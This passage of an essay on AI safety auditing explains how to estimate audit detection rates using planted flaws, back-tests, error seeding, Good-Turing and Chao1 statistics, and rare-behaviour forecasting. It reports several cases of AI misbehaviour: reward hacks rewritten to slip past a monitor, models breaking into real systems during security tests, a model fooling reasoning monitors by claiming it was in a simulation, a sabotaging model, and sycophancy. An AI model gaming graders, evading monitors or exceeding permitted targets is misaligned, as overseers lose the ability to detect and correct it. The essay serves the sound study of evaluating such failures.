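Planted examples can also test recognition alone. The same report describes how the company tested the monitors that read a model's training transcripts by giving them examples of reward hacking. The monitors detected about 90% of the types often enough to rate them as severe. One type they missed was a hack in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it. When Mythos Preview could rewrite examples repeatedly and read the monitor's reasoning between attempts, about 40% of the hacks tested fell below the severe threshold. These figures are useful estimates of $P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{recorded})$ only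 for kinds of reward hacking that somebody had already thought of.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planting a flaw can leave traces that make it easier to find than a naturally acquired one. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents to believe false facts. An auditor could often discover the planted fact by asking whether the model had any surprising beliefs, because the training documents tended to describe the fact as surprising. Training data wouldn't describe a naturally acquired flaw this way. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely during training.

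*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models trained in different ways to show the same quirk. The researchers tried to match how often each model showed the quirk, since a stronger quirk is easier to notice. The training method still strongly affected how easily interpretability tools revealed it. A tool's success rate on one set of planted flaws may therefore be a poor predictor of its success on another.

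Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, by damaging the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that showed the same quirk 71% of the time, but in ordinary conversation one replied normally while the other repeated itself. Across 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into likely words, tended to show quirks more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool could therefore fail on a planted flaw and succeed on a natural one, though 19 models with only three quirks are too few to prove that the damage hid the quirks.

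Artificial tests may be harder than they look, which would weaken a common defence of them. *Pando* (2026) plants simple decision rules in models, such as when to recommend buying a car, and argues that tools which struggle in this favourable setting are unlikely to cope with real audits. But Wang and colleagues found that planting the rules had damaged many of Pando's models. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method and tried nine tools on both versions. For one tool, the logit lens, the rule tended to become easier to recover in the models whose general abilities improved most. At least for that tool, the original setting may have been less favourable than it seemed.

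Wang and colleagues recommend averaging a flawed model's weights with those of the original model, which keeps some of the flaw and reduces the side effects. Auditors could also be tested on flaws that nobody designed. For example, a developer could give them the model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code and say only that it had received some extra training. The auditors would then be looking for a side effect that had surprised other researchers, but they would have to be people who had not already read about it.

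A planted flaw, however realistic, is unknown only to the people searching for it. The red team had to think of it first, and red teams probably think most easily of harms that experts already discuss. If every red team plants flattery, sabotage and secret loyalties, a search could find all of them and still miss a kind of failure that no red team would think to plant.

### Trying old tests on later failures

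A dated back-test uses real flaws instead of artificial ones. The tester picks a failure that became known on a certain date, collects the test items, criteria and graders that existed before then, and runs them on the system that had the failure. For GPT-4o's sycophancy, the tester would run benchmarks from before 24 April 2025 on the version of the model that OpenAI withdrew.

The tester should report elicitation (whether the old items made the model flatter anyone) separately from recognition (whether the old criteria and graders flag a transcript in which it did). Running the same tests on the model's previous version would show how often they raise false alarms. If frozen benchmarks flagged 6 of 30 such failures, the detection rate would be 20%, with a plausible range from about 8% to 39%. This rate would apply only to failures that somebody eventually noticed.

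Anthropic has done part of this for its audits and monitors, though not for a benchmark. In 2026 it disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security evaluations that a partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic says its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It considers the underlying problems, recklessness and biased reasoning, to be worse examples of known failures. But it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted targets, so the audits missed the severity at least partly because they did not elicit the behaviour.

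The company also tried its newer monitors on the old transcripts. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. Others that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and they accepted this. The results help in judging whether Anthropic would catch a repeat, but not whether it would have caught the incidents at the time, because it developed some of the monitors later.

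A proper back-test has to prevent leakage, which is later knowledge influencing a test of earlier tools. Suppose a tester applies criteria from 2024 with a judge model from 2026. The judge was probably trained on articles about the GPT-4o update, so it may flag flattery that a 2024 judge would have passed. An auditor model that invents test conversations has the same problem. The tester therefore has to freeze the written criteria and also use judge and auditor models trained before the failure became known.

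A tester can roughly measure leakage by running an old judge model and a new one on the same transcripts. Suppose the old judge flags 20% of the flattering replies and the new one flags 70%. Some of that gap may exist because the new judge is more capable. To check, the tester can compare the two on a failure that was well known before either was trained. If the new judge does only 5 points better there, leakage probably explains much of the 50-point gap.

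Human graders are harder to freeze at an earlier date because people can't forget what they have learned. A grader today may read a vague criterion such as "acts in the user's interest" as covering flattery, though a grader in 2024 might not have. The tester could look for graders who haven't heard of the failure and mix the relevant transcripts with ordinary ones. It would also help to preserve old ratings and grading instructions and to keep withdrawn models available to researchers.

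### Estimating what remains

Testers can also estimate how many failures a search has missed. Error seeding, which the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed in the 1970s, uses planted flaws for this. Suppose a red team plants 20 flaws in a system, and testers find 12 of them along with 9 natural ones. They found 60% of the planted flaws. If they also found 60% of the natural ones, the system has

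$$\frac{9}{12/20} = 15$$

natural flaws, of which 6 remain unfound.

The estimate is rough even if planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. With 12 successes in 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so there could be between about 11 and 25 natural flaws. The error is larger if planted flaws are easier to find. Testers who catch 60% of planted flaws but only 30% of natural ones would have found 9 of 30 natural flaws and missed 21.

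Anthropic's investigation of its security incidents included a similar check. After finding a fourth incident that its first search had missed, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16. The scan's designers also knew about those four incidents and may have made it better at finding similar ones.

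Other methods need no planted flaws and use only how often each kind of failure has appeared. Suppose a search finds 60 failures, and reviewers sort them into 20 kinds. Eight kinds appeared once and four appeared twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{8}{60} \approx 13\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ is the number of failures. To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 60 failures at random. There is an 8 in 60 chance that it was the only example of its kind, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen the other 59. The method is named after Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good.

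The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds:

$$20 + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 20 + \frac{64}{8} = 28$$

Here $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice. So at least eight kinds probably remain undiscovered. The true number could be much higher, because a search of this size may contain no sign of very rare kinds.

Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied them to software in *STADS* (2018). Each test input is like a captured animal, and the species are whatever the tester wants to discover, such as different program behaviours. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how this helps even when testing finds no errors. An error would be a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals any new species is an upper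 limit on the chance that it exposes an error.

These estimates are harder to use for language models because people disagree about what counts as a kind of failure. If a second reviewer decided that four of the eight single failures belonged to larger groups, the chance of a new kind would fall from 13% to 7%. The Chao1 estimate would fall from 28 to 18, which is fewer than the 20 kinds the first reviewer counted. Software may also leave a third or more of the failures ungrouped, as in the ProbeLLM results, and counting each one as a separate kind would sharply raise the estimates. Testers should at least report the results for several reasonable groupings.

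The calculations also assume that each failure is a random draw from the same source. An automated search that returns to promising areas breaks this assumption. It finds many examples of a few kinds of failure, so the search looks more complete than it is. A random sample of conversations fits the assumption better, although collecting 60 failures this way would take longer.

### Forecasting a behaviour that has a name

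A behaviour that never appears in a thousand tests may still appear among billions of real requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this from small tests. They first measure each request's elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to produce the behaviour. For example, if a model complies with a request for dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts, the request's elicitation probability is 0.1%. A single refusal could not distinguish that probability from zero.

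Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. In an invented example, one request in 100 exceeds 0.1%, and one in 1,000 exceeds 1%. Between those points, $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third for each further tenfold increase, one request in 10,000 will exceed about 4.6%, and one in 100,000 about 13%. A test of 1,000 requests can in this way warn of a much more effective request that it never included.

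The team tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, the method forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some forecasts were much further off, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method had an average error of a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The tested method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

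These forecasts apply only to a behaviour that somebody has already specified, because the method needs a rule for deciding whether each response contains it. Without a rule for identifying unrequested deletions, Jones and colleagues couldn't calculate the probability of one, however many mailboxes they tested. Good-Turing instead estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, but can't predict what it will be or how much harm it will do. If an open-ended search found a chatbot discouraging a user from seeing friends, testers could then write a rule for that behaviour and forecast how often it would appear among millions of users.

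### Tests that don't match use

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests come from the same source as real ones, as does anyone who uses a Good-Turing estimate to predict failures in use. If no test mailbox is nearly full, neither calculation will include the deletions.

Audits are often easy to tell apart from real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scores Petri's coding audits by a "realism win rate", which is higher when audit transcripts are harder to distinguish from real ones. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the average from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is some evidence that artificial tests had not distorted that behaviour. Other behaviours might be more sensitive to realism.

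The system and its uses also change. OpenAI's update made GPT-4o noticeably different within two days, and an estimate based on the earlier version's failures would not have covered the new one. An unchanged model can also become harmful when its circumstances change. Anthropic notes that the saboteur model it missed would have caused no harm in the company's current internal use, but could have if staff had introduced a new tool that triggered the behaviour. Testers therefore need to repeat their estimates after major changes, and should give old failures less weight in the new estimates.

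### Failures that reviewers cannot recognise

All of these methods depend on somebody recognising failures. Suppose that, besides the 60 failures in the earlier example, the search produced 40 conversations in which a chatbot gradually isolated a user, and the reviewers thought every reply was kind. They would count none of the 40 as failures, so the estimated chance of a new kind would still be 13% and the lower bound would still be 28. Error seeding would not reveal the problem either, because the red team can plant only flaws it recognises.

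None of these methods can therefore count failures of the fourth degree. Researchers could still imitate the situation by choosing reviewers who lack knowledge that the red team has. For example, a pharmacist could train a chatbot to suggest drug combinations that are dangerous for reasons few people know. Reviewers without medical training would look for the flaw, and most would probably miss it. The researchers could then test whether another method exposed it, such as a measure of unusual behaviour or simulated health records with realistic outcomes. This would give a detection rate for methods that don't rely on reviewers recognising the harm, though only for a harm that the pharmacist already understood.
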